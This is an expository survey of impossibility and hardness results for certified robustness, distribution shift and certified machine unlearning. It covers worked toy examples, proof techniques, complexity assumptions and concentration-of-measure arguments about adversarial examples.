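# Impossibility and hardness results for certified robustness and unlearning under distribution shift

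## Certificates, distribution shift and unlearning defined

A machine-learning model is a program whose internal numbers (parameters) a training algorithm has fitted to examples. Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that a model's output, or its error rate, stays within a stated bound when someone alters the inputs or when the data drift away from those used in training. Certified unlearning is a mathematical guarantee that any remaining effect of chosen training examples on a model is within a stated bound. Impossibility results show that no procedure can give such a guarantee under certain conditions. Hardness results show that a procedure can give one only by using a prohibitive amount of data, computing time or memory, or by losing too much accuracy.

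These guarantees address practical concerns. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) recount in *Lipschitz Thinking* that an input change too small to see or hear can flip the predicted class in many trained networks, and testing a model against known attacks gives no information about untried ones. Unlearning originates in privacy laws such as the European Union's GDPR, which give people a right to have their data deleted. He, Yang and Chang (2025), in *Beyond Uniform Deletion*, read that right as covering the data's influence on trained models as well as the stored records.

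### Error and robust error

A classifier is a function $f$ that takes an input $x$ and returns a label. The data distribution $P$ gives the probability of each pair of an input $x$ and its correct label $y$. The classifier's error is the probability that $f(x) \neq y$.

Take points in the plane, each of them red or blue, and a classifier that answers "red" when the two coordinates add up to more than zero and "blue" otherwise. Its decision boundary is a diagonal line through the origin. Suppose that $P$ puts a quarter of the probability on each of four points:

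| Point | Coordinates | Correct label | Prediction | ℓ2 distance to boundary | ℓ∞ distance to boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | red | red | 2.12 | 1.50 |
| B | (0.5, 0.3) | red | red | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| C | (−3, −2) | blue | blue | 3.54 | 2.50 |
| D | (−1, 2) | blue | red | 0.71 | 0.50 |

The classifier gets D wrong, so its error is 25%.

Now let an adversary move each input before the classifier receives it. The perturbation budget $r$ is the largest move allowed, and it means nothing until someone names a norm, which is a way of measuring the move. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line length. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change in any single coordinate. In two dimensions the adversary can reach a disc around the point under ℓ2 and a square under ℓ∞, as Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, illustrate in their survey of the field. (Most papers write the budget as ε. The letter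 $r$ keeps it apart from the ε of unlearning, which measures something else.)

Robust error is the share of inputs on which some allowed move makes the classifier wrong:

$$R_r(f) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\text{there is an } x' \text{ with } \|x'-x\| \le r \text{ and } f(x') \neq y\big].$$

With $r = 0$ this is the ordinary error. With an ℓ2 budget of 2 it rises to 50%, because the adversary can push B over the line and D is already wrong. With an ℓ∞ budget of 2 it is 75%, because the adversary can push A over the line too. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) computes the same quantity geometrically in its proofs. It takes the region where the classifier errs on a given class, widens it by $r$ in every direction, and measures how much of that class falls inside.

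In this toy example, no classifier can achieve zero robust error once the ℓ2 budget $r$ passes 1.14. Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, point out that zero robust error requires the classes to lie at least $2r$ apart. B is red, D is blue, and they are 2.27 apart. With a budget above 1.14, an adversary can move either of them to the midpoint between them, and whatever label a classifier gives the midpoint is wrong for one of the two.

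The formula compares $f(x')$ with the label of the *original* point. One could instead compare it with the correct label of the moved point, and *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) shows that this choice can matter greatly. Suppose the input is a string of bits and the correct label is the parity (odd or even) of some of them. Flipping one of those bits changes the correct label. With a budget of one bit, the perfectly correct function therefore has a robust error of 100% under the formula above and zero under the alternative. However, nobody can evaluate the alternative without knowing correct labels away from the data. In general neither quantity bounds the other, so a theorem about one need not hold for the other. The difference hardly matters for photographs and tiny budgets, because a faint change to a picture of a cat doesn't change its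 correct label.

Photographs are high-dimensional inputs. The standard small benchmark CIFAR-10 consists of 32-by-32-pixel colour images in ten classes, so each input is a list of 3,072 numbers, usually scaled to run from 0 to 1 in 255 steps. An ℓ2 budget of 36/255 lets an adversary change one of those numbers by 36 steps, or all of them by about two thirds of a step each. An ℓ∞ budget of one step lets the adversary change every number by one step, which is an ℓ2 change of about 55/255. Budgets in different norms are therefore not directly comparable, and the gap between them grows with the dimension.

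### Certificates

A certificate is a proof that a given model's output or error stays within a stated bound for every change in a stated set. The table contains certificates for the classifier in the plane. The distance from A to the boundary is 2.12, so no ℓ2 move shorter than that can change the prediction at A.

Neural networks have no such simple formula, so their certificates usually rely on a lower bound on the distance to the decision boundary. One common method uses the Lipschitz constant $L$, the most that the network's vector of class scores can change per unit change in the input. If the top score at $x$ exceeds the runner-up by a margin $M$, then no ℓ2 change smaller than $M/(L\sqrt{2})$ can alter the prediction. For example, a network built to have $L = 1$ has a certified radius of about 0.35, or 90/255, on an image where its margin is 0.5. The true distance to the boundary may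 be much larger.

A certificate proves that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. The classifier in the plane is provably stable at D for every ℓ2 move shorter than 0.71, but its prediction is wrong throughout. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly *and* for which it has a certificate at the given budget. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, report a CIFAR-10 network with an ordinary accuracy of 92.7%. Its certified accuracy is 81.7% at an ℓ2 budget of 36/255, 68.6% at 72/255 and 55.8% at 108/255. At 72/255, about 24% of the test images receive a correct label but no certificate. An adversary could flip some of these labels, while others may be safe but have a bound too loose to prove it. The true accuracy under attack lies between certified accuracy, which can only underestimate it, and accuracy measured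 against actual attacks, which can only overestimate it.

A classifier can be robust without being provably so, and the reverse is also possible. Brau and colleagues describe an extreme case of each. The first is a network that is hard to fool but provides no way to prove it. The second is a linear classifier that is trivial to certify, but whose points all lie so close to the decision boundary that the certificates are worthless.

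A certifier is a program that takes a model, an input and a budget, and outputs either "robust" or "not verified". It is *sound* if it never outputs "robust" when an adversary could succeed. It is *complete* if it always outputs "robust" when no adversary could. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a survey of formal verification, describes soundness as ruling out missed violations and completeness as ruling out false alarms. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a program that always outputs "not verified" is sound and one that always outputs "robust" is complete. Achieving both with a practical amount of computation is hard. Researchers nearly always give up some completeness rather than soundness, since a certificate that may be false is not a proof. Probabilistic certifiers are a partial exception because they allow a small, fixed chance of wrongly certifying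 an input, say one in a thousand. Randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a vote, produces certificates of this kind.

### Distribution shift

Everything so far assumes that the model's data always comes from the same distribution $P$. A distribution shift is a difference between the distribution $P$ used in training and the distribution $Q$ on which people use the model. In a covariate shift, the frequencies of the inputs change but the correct label of each input stays the same. For example, if point D grows to 70% of the data, the error of the classifier in the plane rises from 25% to 70%, even though its rule and the labels stay the same. If points at D turned red, that would be a distribution shift but not a covariate shift.

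No classifier could carry a useful guarantee against every possible $Q$, so certificates for shift cover only bounded shifts, in which $Q$ lies within a stated distance of $P$. Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, argue against distances such as total variation, which compares the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to the same events. If every image becomes slightly brighter, the old and new sets of images may not overlap at all, and total variation then takes its maximum value of one even though the images have barely changed. They use the Wasserstein distance instead. If $P$ is a heap of sand to be moved into the shape of $Q$, the Wasserstein distance is the smallest possible average distance that a grain travels. In their version each grain keeps its label, because turning a red grain blue counts as an infinite distance. The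 shift to 70% D therefore falls outside every finite Wasserstein bound, because it raises the share of blue points. Covariate shifts and bounded Wasserstein shifts overlap, but neither kind contains the other.

The per-input adversary turns out to be a special case. Replace the average distance by the *largest* distance that any grain travels, which gives the ∞-Wasserstein distance $W_\infty$. Then

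$$R_r(f) = \sup_{Q:\, W_\infty(P,Q)\le r}\ \Pr_{(x,y)\sim Q}[f(x)\neq y].$$

Robust error at budget $r$ equals the worst ordinary error over all shifts that move no point by more than $r$. An adversary who picks the worst $x'$ within $r$ of each $x$ produces such a shift. Conversely, no such shift can cause more error than this adversary, who already makes the worst allowed move for every point. Pydi and Jog prove the technical step, that the worst moves together form a valid probability distribution.

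A bound on the average move restrains the adversary less than a bound on each point's move. Every shift that moves no point by more than $r$ also has an average move of at most $r$, so a guarantee against average-bounded shifts implies the per-input guarantee, as a lemma in *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) confirms. The converse is false, as the four points show. With a fixed ℓ2 budget of 0.7 per point, the adversary can flip only B, for a robust error of 50%. With an *average* budget of 0.7, the adversary can leave C and D in place and move A by 2.12 and B by 0.57. The average move over the four points is then 0.67, and the error reaches 75%.

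### Unlearning and differential privacy

Machine unlearning deals with changes to the training data rather than to the input. A training algorithm run on a training set $S$ produces the model $\text{Train}(S)$. Someone then requests the removal of some examples, the forget set $F$, which leaves the retain set $S \setminus F$. The retraining target is $\text{Train}(S \setminus F)$, the model that training from scratch on the retain set would give. An unlearning algorithm takes the old model and the request and tries to reach this target with less computation than retraining.

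Training is usually random (it starts from random parameters and shuffles the data), so the target is a probability distribution over models, and the sensible demand is that two distributions be hard to tell apart. Write $M_{\text{un}}$ for the model after unlearning and $M_{\text{re}}$ for the retrained one. The algorithm achieves (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every training set, every permitted forget set and every set $T$ of possible models,

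$$\Pr[M_{\text{un}} \in T] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M_{\text{re}} \in T] + \delta, \quad \text{and the same with } M_{\text{un}} \text{ and } M_{\text{re}} \text{ exchanged.}$$

The parameter ε limits how much the probability of any outcome can differ between the unlearned model and a retrained one. If a retrained model would show some telltale feature with probability 10% and δ is zero, then with ε = 0.1 the unlearned model shows it with a probability between 9% and 11%. With ε = 1 the range is roughly 4% to 27%, and with ε = 5 it is under 0.1% to about 99%, which is almost no guarantee. δ is a small allowance for rare events that break the ε limit. Setting both to zero means exact unlearning, which retraining from scratch achieves by definition.

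Some theorems instead measure the gap by a Rényi divergence, which belongs to a family of distances between distributions and has an order α greater than 1. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) quotes the rule that a Rényi bound of ε at order α gives (ε + log(1/δ)/(α − 1), δ)-unlearning for any δ between 0 and 1. For example, a Rényi bound of 0.5 at order 11 gives an ε of about 1.65 at δ = 0.00001.

Definitions of unlearning differ in the reference model they use. Some compare with plain retraining, as above. Others compare with the output of the unlearning algorithm itself when it starts from a model trained on the retain set and receives an empty request. The definition in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) covers both, because it requires only that *some* algorithm with no access to the forget set produce nearly the same distribution. Definitions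 also differ in whether the unlearning algorithm may consult the whole original training set or only a short summary of it, and lower bounds on memory depend on which is allowed.

A model can successfully unlearn an example and still classify it correctly. If someone withdraws one photograph of a cat from a training set with thousands of cats, the retrained model will probably still recognise that cat, and the unlearned model should too. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, would call this task "untraining" and keep the word "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour, of which the forget set is only a sample. The formula above covers only untraining, so a model can satisfy it perfectly and still keep everything it learned about the subject from the retain set.

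Differential privacy, an older guarantee, provides a baseline. A training algorithm is (ε, δ)-differentially private if the same pair of inequalities holds between its outputs on any two datasets that differ in one example. Such an algorithm gives unlearning with no later update. Because training already hides whether any given example was present, the existing model is close enough to the retraining target, and the company can answer a deletion request by leaving the model alone. *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses* (Regehr, Kamath and Lowy, 2026) explains that training with ε/$m$ per example is enough to cover up to $m$ deletions at a total of ε (with δ = 0). For a hundred deletions at ε = 1, that means 0.01 per example, which is a severe demand. The method is wasteful because training must hide every possible forget set before anyone knows which one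 will come up.

The noise can be enormous. Koloskova and colleagues describe a crude relative of this approach, which shrinks the finished model's parameter vector to a fixed maximum length and then adds random noise to every parameter. With a maximum length of 1, ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the noise in each parameter has a standard deviation of about 9.7, which would overwhelm the learned values. Retraining gives a perfect guarantee but requires a full training run for every request. Unlearning researchers look for methods between the two.

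Unlearnable data are examples that somebody alters before release so that models trained on them perform badly on clean data. Despite the similar name, this is a separate subject from unlearning, which removes the effect of chosen examples from a model that has already learned from them.

### The questions these definitions raise

B and D have shown that for some distributions and budgets, no classifier has low robust error. Where one does exist, can a training algorithm find it from a reasonable number of examples in a reasonable time? If a trained network is robust, can a sound certifier prove it? Does a guarantee that holds on $P$ also hold on $Q$? Can the owner of a model provably remove training data from it with less computation than retraining would take?

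## What an impossibility result says and how it is proved

The answer to any of these questions may be "no", but a "no" can be a strong claim or a weak one. Researchers prove four kinds, and readers often mistake one for another:

- For some task, no procedure succeeds.
- For the particular task at hand, no procedure succeeds.
- No efficient procedure succeeds, although a slow one may.
- No method from a certain family succeeds.

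To prove that there is a task on which no procedure succeeds, a researcher may invent one. Points B and D are enough to show that some distributions allow no perfectly robust classifier, but they don't show whether this is true of photographs. Proving it for photographs would require facts about them, for example that many cat pictures lie within twice the budget of some dog picture. People classify slightly altered pictures well, which suggests that no such proof exists for small budgets.

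"Efficient" usually means that the number of steps stays below some fixed power of the input size (polynomial time). *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan, 2019) separates computational limits from other kinds by describing five possible "worlds" for a learning task. In the first and worst, no robust classifier exists, so a faster computer does not help. This is sometimes due to concentration of measure, the tendency of high-dimensional data to lie near the edge of any large region. In the second, a robust classifier exists but takes too long to run. In the third, a fast one exists, but training it needs far more examples than ordinary learning does; this is the only world where more data can help. In the fourth, the examples suffice but training takes too long, and in the fifth, none of these obstacles applies.

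Limits on a family of methods are the easiest to read too much into. The problem 3SUM asks whether three of $n$ given numbers add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about $n^2$ steps. Theorists proved that any method needs roughly $n^2$ steps if it uses the numbers only to test whether combinations of three of them are positive, negative or zero. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) nevertheless gives an algorithm that takes about $n^{1.9992}$ steps. The algorithm turns the numbers into a graph and counts triangles by multiplying matrices. The older proof is still correct, but it doesn't cover such a method.

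### "For every" and "there is"

Proving that each classifier fails on some distribution is different from proving that all classifiers fail on the same distribution. Suppose that only one input can ever occur, and that its label is always red under one distribution and always blue under another. A classifier must answer "red" or "blue", so it is always wrong under one of the two distributions. Yet each distribution has a perfect classifier, and a single labelled example is enough to choose it.

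A defender who learns that each classifier fails on at least one distribution should therefore collect data from the distribution that matters. If every classifier fails on that distribution, more data will not help, and the defender has to change the task, perhaps by accepting a smaller perturbation budget or by measuring something else about each input.

The order of the quantifiers also matters for the adversary. If for every classifier there is an adversary who defeats it, that adversary may need to know the classifier, so keeping the model secret might help the defender. If one adversary defeats every classifier, secrecy doesn't help. Moving B and D to their midpoint is an attack of this second kind, because it requires no knowledge of the model. Degwekar and colleagues use the stronger order, defining a task as hard to learn robustly only if a single efficient adversary reduces every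 efficiently learned classifier to guessing.

Some unlearning algorithms receive only the model and the forget set. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026) point out in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* that no bound on these algorithms can cover every training algorithm, because a training algorithm could store a copy of its whole training set inside the model, and the unlearning algorithm could then recover the retain set exactly. Their bounds therefore depend on the training algorithm.

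### The two-point argument

An information-theoretic limit holds no matter how much computing power a procedure has. The simplest way to prove one is to construct two possible worlds that produce similar data but require different answers.

Suppose one coin lands heads 40% of the time and another lands heads 60% of the time. A procedure receives the result of one flip and must name the coin that was flipped. The total variation distance $t$ between the coins is the largest difference between their probabilities for the same event. Here, the event "heads" gives the largest difference, so $t = 0.2$.

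Let $H$ be the set of results on which the procedure answers "the 60% coin". If the coin is really the 40% one, the procedure errs with probability $P_{40}(H)$. If it is the 60% one, the procedure errs with probability $1 - P_{60}(H)$. These two error probabilities add up to

$$1 - \big(P_{60}(H) - P_{40}(H)\big) \ge 1 - t,$$

so the larger of them is at least $(1-t)/2$, which is 0.4. The obvious rule, "60%" on heads and "40%" on tails, achieves exactly this. A rule that always answers "60%" never errs in one world but always errs in the other. Random guessing doesn't get around the bound either, because a randomized rule is an average of fixed ones.

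More data usually makes the worlds easier to tell apart. With three flips, $t$ rises to about 0.30 and the bound falls to 35%. With 101 flips, the best rule errs about 2% of the time. In cases like this, a two-point argument proves that a minimum number of examples is needed, not that the task is impossible.

For an impossibility result to hold for any amount of data, $t$ must stay below some limit smaller than 1 as the data grow. The simplest way to ensure this is to make the two worlds produce identical data, so that $t = 0$ and the bound is 50%. This happens when B and D are both moved to their midpoint. A classifier's error probabilities on the two points then add up to at least 1, and each point has probability 1/4, so no classifier can have a robust error below 25% at an ℓ2 budget above 1.14. Distribution shift can have the same effect. If $Q$ contains inputs that never occur under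 $P$, no amount of data from $P$ can show whether those inputs are red or blue.

### The packing argument

A packing argument uses many worlds whose required answers are far apart. It suits guarantees such as unlearning, which bound the ratio of two probabilities by $e^{\varepsilon}$.

Suppose there are situations numbered 1 to 1,000. In situation $i$, a reference procedure outputs the number $i$ with probability at least 95%. A second procedure receives the same input in every situation, so it always has the same output distribution, $T$. With δ = 0, the guarantee requires $T$ and the reference distribution to agree to within a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$ in every situation.

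The second procedure must then output each number $i$ with a probability of at least $0.95\,e^{-\varepsilon}$. These 1,000 probabilities cannot add up to more than one, so

$$1000 \times 0.95 \times e^{-\varepsilon} \le 1, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \varepsilon \ge \ln 950 \approx 6.86.$$

With $N$ situations, each of whose references puts a probability of at least $1-u$ on its own region of outputs, and with no overlap between the regions, the same steps give

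$$\varepsilon \ge \ln N + \ln(1-u).$$

An ε of 6.86 provides almost no guarantee. Allowing a positive δ changes the last term to $\ln(1-u-\delta)$, which makes no visible difference when δ is 0.00001.

The bound grows only with the logarithm of $N$, so it is 13.8 for a million situations and 0.64 for two. When there are few situations, counting misses gives a better bound. With two regions, $T$ must miss at least one of them at least half the time, while the reference for that region misses it at most 5% of the time. The ratio of these two probabilities is at least 10, so ε is at least $\ln 10$, or 2.30. If the references never miss, no finite ε is possible, even with two situations.

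Radić and colleagues prove both bounds for Rényi divergences, and their bounds approach those above as the order α grows. At order 2, the bound for 1,000 situations is 6.81 instead of 6.86. In their application, the situations are training sets that yield the same model but need different models after the same deletion. Regehr and colleagues let the unlearning algorithm consult the whole training set, so they cannot assume identical inputs. They instead choose training sets that become identical after deletion.

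### Reductions

A faster computer would not get around either argument. A computational hardness result instead concerns tasks that some procedure can solve, but too slowly. The usual proof is a reduction, which quickly translates every instance of a problem believed to be hard into an instance of the new task. Anyone with a fast solver for the new task could then solve the old problem fast too.

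The satisfiability problem is to decide whether a formula can be made true by setting each of its variables to true (1) or false (0). One such formula is "(*a* or *b*) and (not *a* or *c*) and (not *b* or not *c*)". We can turn it into a classifier that takes the values of *a*, *b* and *c* as three input bits and outputs "red" if they make the formula true and "blue" if they don't. The input 000 is blue. Suppose a certifier is given this classifier, the input 000 and a perturbation budget of three flipped bits, which lets the adversary reach every possible input. The prediction at 000 is stable exactly when no input satisfies the formula. Here 010 satisfies it, so a sound certifier must output "not verified".

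With three variables, anyone can check all eight inputs by hand. With 300 variables there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ inputs. A certifier that was sound and complete and never needed more than $n^2$ steps for $n$ variables would decide the matter in 90,000 steps, and the same trick would work for any formula. (If the all-zero input already satisfies the formula, there is nothing left to decide.)

P is the class of problems that are easy to solve, and NP is the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Every problem in NP reduces to satisfiability, so a certifier like this would prove that P = NP, a startling and important result. Lance Fortnow explains in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the Computational Complexity blog, that tens of thousands of problems are equivalent in this way, so either all of them have fast solvers or none does.

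The translation has to run from the old problem to the new task. Translating certification into satisfiability would show only that certification is no harder than satisfiability. The translation must also keep instances small. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow gives the example of a new satisfiability algorithm that provides no faster way to plan a travelling salesman's route, because translating the route problem into satisfiability creates too many variables.

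A reduction from satisfiability proves hardness only in the worst case. If P ≠ NP, then for every fast certifier there are networks on which it fails, but these may not resemble the networks people train. Fortnow makes the same point about satisfiability, for which existing solvers may work well on the formulas people care about. Theorems about learning need more than worst-case hardness, because a learner receives random examples. They usually start from problems that seem hard on random instances, and most such problems come from cryptography.

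### Which assumptions the theorems need

Every reduction of this kind shows that the new task is hard if the old problem is hard. Hardness results for robustness rely mainly on four assumptions. The weakest is P ≠ NP, which is the assumption behind the hardness of exact certification. The second is that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to invert on random inputs. The third is that learning parity with noise is hard. The fourth is that public-key encryption exists, so that anyone can encrypt a message with a published key but only the owner of a secret key can feasibly decrypt it. Degwekar and colleagues use one-way functions for one of their theorems on robust learning. For another they use learning parity with noise, at parameter settings that also give public-key encryption.

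In learning parity with noise, the task is to recover a secret string of $d$ bits from labeled examples. Each example is a random string $x$, and its label is the parity of the bits of $x$ at the positions where the secret has a 1. If the secret is 101 and $x$ is 110, only the first and third bits of $x$ count, and their sum is 1, so the label is "odd". Without noise, one can find the secret from slightly more than $d$ examples by solving linear equations. The noise flips each label with a fixed probability, say 10%. One could still pick $d$ examples and hope that all their labels are correct. For $d = 100$ this happens about once in 38,000 attempts, which a computer can manage, but for $d = 1{,}000$ the chance is about 2 in 10⁴⁶. Better methods exist, but *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026) uses the standard assumption that no randomized polynomial-time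 algorithm recovers a random secret with constant probability once $d$ is large.

The existence of public-key encryption and the hardness of learning parity with noise each imply that one-way functions exist, which in turn implies P ≠ NP. A proof that P = NP would therefore refute all four assumptions, while a proof that P ≠ NP would leave the other three open.

### The state of these assumptions in late 2026

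None of the four has been refuted, but several related hypotheses have. The 3SUM hypothesis was that no algorithm improves on the exponent 2 by any fixed amount. A similar hypothesis, with exponent 3, concerned all-pairs shortest paths, the problem of finding the shortest route between every two of $n$ places. Alman and Vassilevska Williams refuted both in October 2026, with exponents of 1.9992 and 2.9995. Claude, an AI model from Anthropic, discovered the algorithm and verified the main results in Lean, a program that checks proofs.

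Later that month a model from OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, under which the time to solve satisfiability must grow exponentially with the number of variables, even when each clause has only three variables. This also refuted the strong form of the hypothesis. In Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Fortnow had written that nobody could be completely confident in the strong form, but he thought a disproof unlikely in the near future. He put the unique games conjecture, which concerns the hardness of finding approximate solutions, in the same group. OpenAI released a proof of that conjecture in October, as he reports in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026).

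When an assumption is refuted, the theorems that start from it remain correct but no longer support their conclusions. The conclusions may still be true, as Fortnow notes about the exponential time hypothesis. They may also be false, and the reduction can help show it. Researchers had reduced 3SUM to a problem about triangles in graphs and taken this as evidence that the triangle problem was hard. Alman and Vassilevska Williams then found a faster algorithm for a version of the triangle problem, and through the reductions this gave a faster algorithm for 3SUM.

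P versus NP was still open on December 3, 2026, when Fortnow published his post. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI had each released a proof of its algebraic counterpart, VP ≠ VNP, which concerns computations that use only additions and multiplications. These proofs do not settle P versus NP, but Aaronson (2026) writes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that theorists had long considered VP ≠ VNP a "warmup" for P ≠ NP.

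In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Gasarch gives a reason to treat P ≠ NP differently from the hypotheses refuted in 2026. A fast algorithm for satisfiability would solve every problem in NP, and he considers this better evidence for P ≠ NP than the failure of many people to find such an algorithm. The refuted hypotheses had no comparable theorem behind them, and neither do one-way functions or learning parity with noise, since nobody has shown that breaking them would solve all of NP. By this reasoning, there is better evidence for the hardness of exact certification than for the hardness of robust learning.

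Martin (2026) reports in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that rumours of a break in RSA, a widely used public-key encryption system, were false. Anthropic did publish a new quantum attack on two newer encryption standards, but it would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations. A panel of cryptographers found no new way for conventional computers to break such systems.

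An earlier theorem on robust learning, which Degwekar and colleagues strengthen, assumes that factoring large numbers is hard. This assumption is asymptotic, meaning that it concerns how fast the required time grows as numbers get longer, so factoring a longer number than anyone has before does not refute it. If the time doubled with every 20 extra bits, a thousand times more computing power would extend the record by about 200 bits, but the time would keep doubling at the same rate. Only an algorithm whose running time stays below a fixed power of the length, for all lengths, would refute the assumption.

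Conversely, a refutation may change nothing in practice. For a million numbers, an exponent of 1.9992 instead of 2 saves about 1% of the running time, even if each step takes no longer than before. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm refuting the exponential time hypothesis tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, more than any computer could store. An asymptotic hardness theorem about robust learning is similarly limited, because it does not give the input size at which training becomes infeasible.

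## Whether a robust classifier exists

With points B and D, no classifier is perfectly robust at larger budgets. Whether the same is true of photographs when the perturbations are too small to see is harder to settle. The best-known argument that it is relies on concentration of measure, the fact that in many high-dimensional spaces almost every point lies close to any set that is not very small. If a classifier's errors form such a set, nearly every input has an error nearby.

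The argument assumes that the data are spread out, roughly like points scattered evenly over a sphere. It also assumes that the classifier misclassifies some fixed share of the points, and that moving a point slightly does not change its correct label.

### How close the nearest error is

Suppose the data are spread evenly over the unit sphere in $d$ dimensions, and a classifier errs on a share μ of it. By the isoperimetric inequality on the sphere, among all error regions of this size, a cap (the part of the sphere on one side of a flat cut) puts the smallest share of the sphere within a given distance of an error. A defender who could choose where the errors fall would therefore put them in a cap.

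The cap contains the points whose coordinate in some direction exceeds a height $h$. In high dimensions one coordinate of a random point is close to normally distributed, with a standard deviation of only $1/\sqrt{d}$, and it exceeds $h$ with probability at most $e^{-dh^2/2}$. Hence

$$\mu \le e^{-dh^2/2}, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad h \le \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\mu)}{d}}.$$

Half of all points have a positive coordinate along the cap's axis, and each of them is within about $h$ of the cap. So at least half the sphere lies within this distance of an error. For μ = 0.001 and $d$ = 3,072, the dimension of a CIFAR-10 image, the distance is about 0.07, whereas two random points on the sphere are typically 1.41 apart. All but 0.1% of the sphere lies within twice this distance of an error.

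Nothing like this happens in three dimensions. On Earth, a cap around the North Pole that covers 0.1% of the surface has a radius of about 400 km, and its edge is some 9,600 km, or about 86 degrees, from the equator. In 3,072 dimensions, the edge of a cap that covers the same share is about three degrees from the equator.

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) proves a bound of this kind on the average distance to an error. Its data lie on two concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.3, one for each class. In 500 dimensions, the errors of the trained networks were nearly as far away as the theorem allows. Making these networks much more robust on such data would therefore require a lower error rate, and even a thousandfold reduction, from 0.1% to 0.0001%, increases the distance by only about half.

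*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) extends the result from the sphere to every space in which widening any set that holds at least half the probability, by some distance $b$, leaves out less than μ. Suppose the error set has probability at least μ, but widening it by $b$ covers no more than half the space. The points left out then hold at least half the probability, so widening that set by $b$ covers more than 1 − μ and must reach an error. This is a contradiction, because every point left out is further than $b$ from every error. The widened error set therefore covers more than half the space, and widening it by $b$ again covers nearly all of it. The proof also works for strings of random bits, where an adversary who flips about 120 bits out of 10,000 can raise an error rate of 1% to 50%.

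*Limitations of Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2018) extends the argument to classes that vary in a roughly Gaussian way. The critical distance is then $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(1/\mu)}$, where σ is the noise level within the class. This distance does not shrink with the dimension, but the adversary can divide it among all $d$ features, so the change to each shrinks like $1/\sqrt{d}$.

### Classifiers that make no errors

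All three theorems require an error rate above zero. Gilmer and colleagues tested the zero-error case with a small network whose decision boundary is always an ellipsoid. With unlimited training data, the network separated the spheres perfectly and had no adversarial examples. With a million training examples, its estimated error rate was about 10⁻²⁰, but it still had adversarial examples. The theorem is of little use at that rate, because its formula gives a distance of 0.43 and the other sphere is only 0.3 away.

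Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, do without errors by assuming more about the data. Let the inputs fill a cube in which every number runs from 0 to 1, and let $U$ be the highest density of a class, where an even spread over the whole cube has density 1. If a classifier assigns at most half the cube to that class, then the share of the class that it gets wrong, or that an adversary with ℓ2 budget $r$ can push to another label, is at least

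$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi r^2}}{2\pi r}.$$

(This version includes a correction of a misprint by Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*.) If ten classes each fill a tenth of the cube evenly, $U$ is 10, and a budget of 1 puts at least 93% of each class at risk. That budget lets the adversary change each number in a CIFAR-10 image by less than 5 of its 255 steps. The theorem holds for every classifier, including a perfect one.

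### Whether the label survives the move

A perfect classifier changes its answer only where the correct label changes. With such a classifier on the ten-class cube, an adversary who moves a point across a boundary has produced a member of another class. The theorem of Shafahi and colleagues then shows that the classes lie close together, as B and D do, not that the classifier has made a mistake. Mahloujifar and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the classifier mislabels the moved point, so they have to start from a classifier with errors.

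Changing each pixel in a photograph of a cat by five steps out of 255 does not make anyone mistake it for a dog. If images of cats and dogs filled the cube evenly, changes of that size would routinely turn one into the other. It is therefore doubtful that photographs are spread out as the theorems require.

### How spread out images are

Almost every point in the cube looks like static. Neighbouring pixels in real images have similar colours, which confines these images to a tiny part of the space. Shafahi and colleagues use a thought experiment to show that this matters more than dimension. They replace each pixel of MNIST, a set of 28-by-28 images of handwritten digits, with a two-by-two block of identical pixels. The dimension quadruples, but the budget needed to defeat every classifier only doubles, as does the length of each image. CIFAR-10 has about as many dimensions as these enlarged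 digits, but its images are more varied, and networks trained on it were far easier to fool.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured the spread by enclosing each class of images in a box aligned with its main directions of variation. They first added flipped, cropped and otherwise edited copies until each class had at least 30,000 images. For pictures of vegetable seeds at 32 by 32 pixels, a typical box fills about 10⁻¹⁰⁶⁷ of the cube. A box that small implies a density so high that the formula guarantees nothing until the adversary can change every pixel value by about half its range. Edited copies are a poor substitute for new photographs, but the estimate would have to be wrong by more than a thousand orders of magnitude for the theorem to guarantee anything at realistic perturbation sizes.

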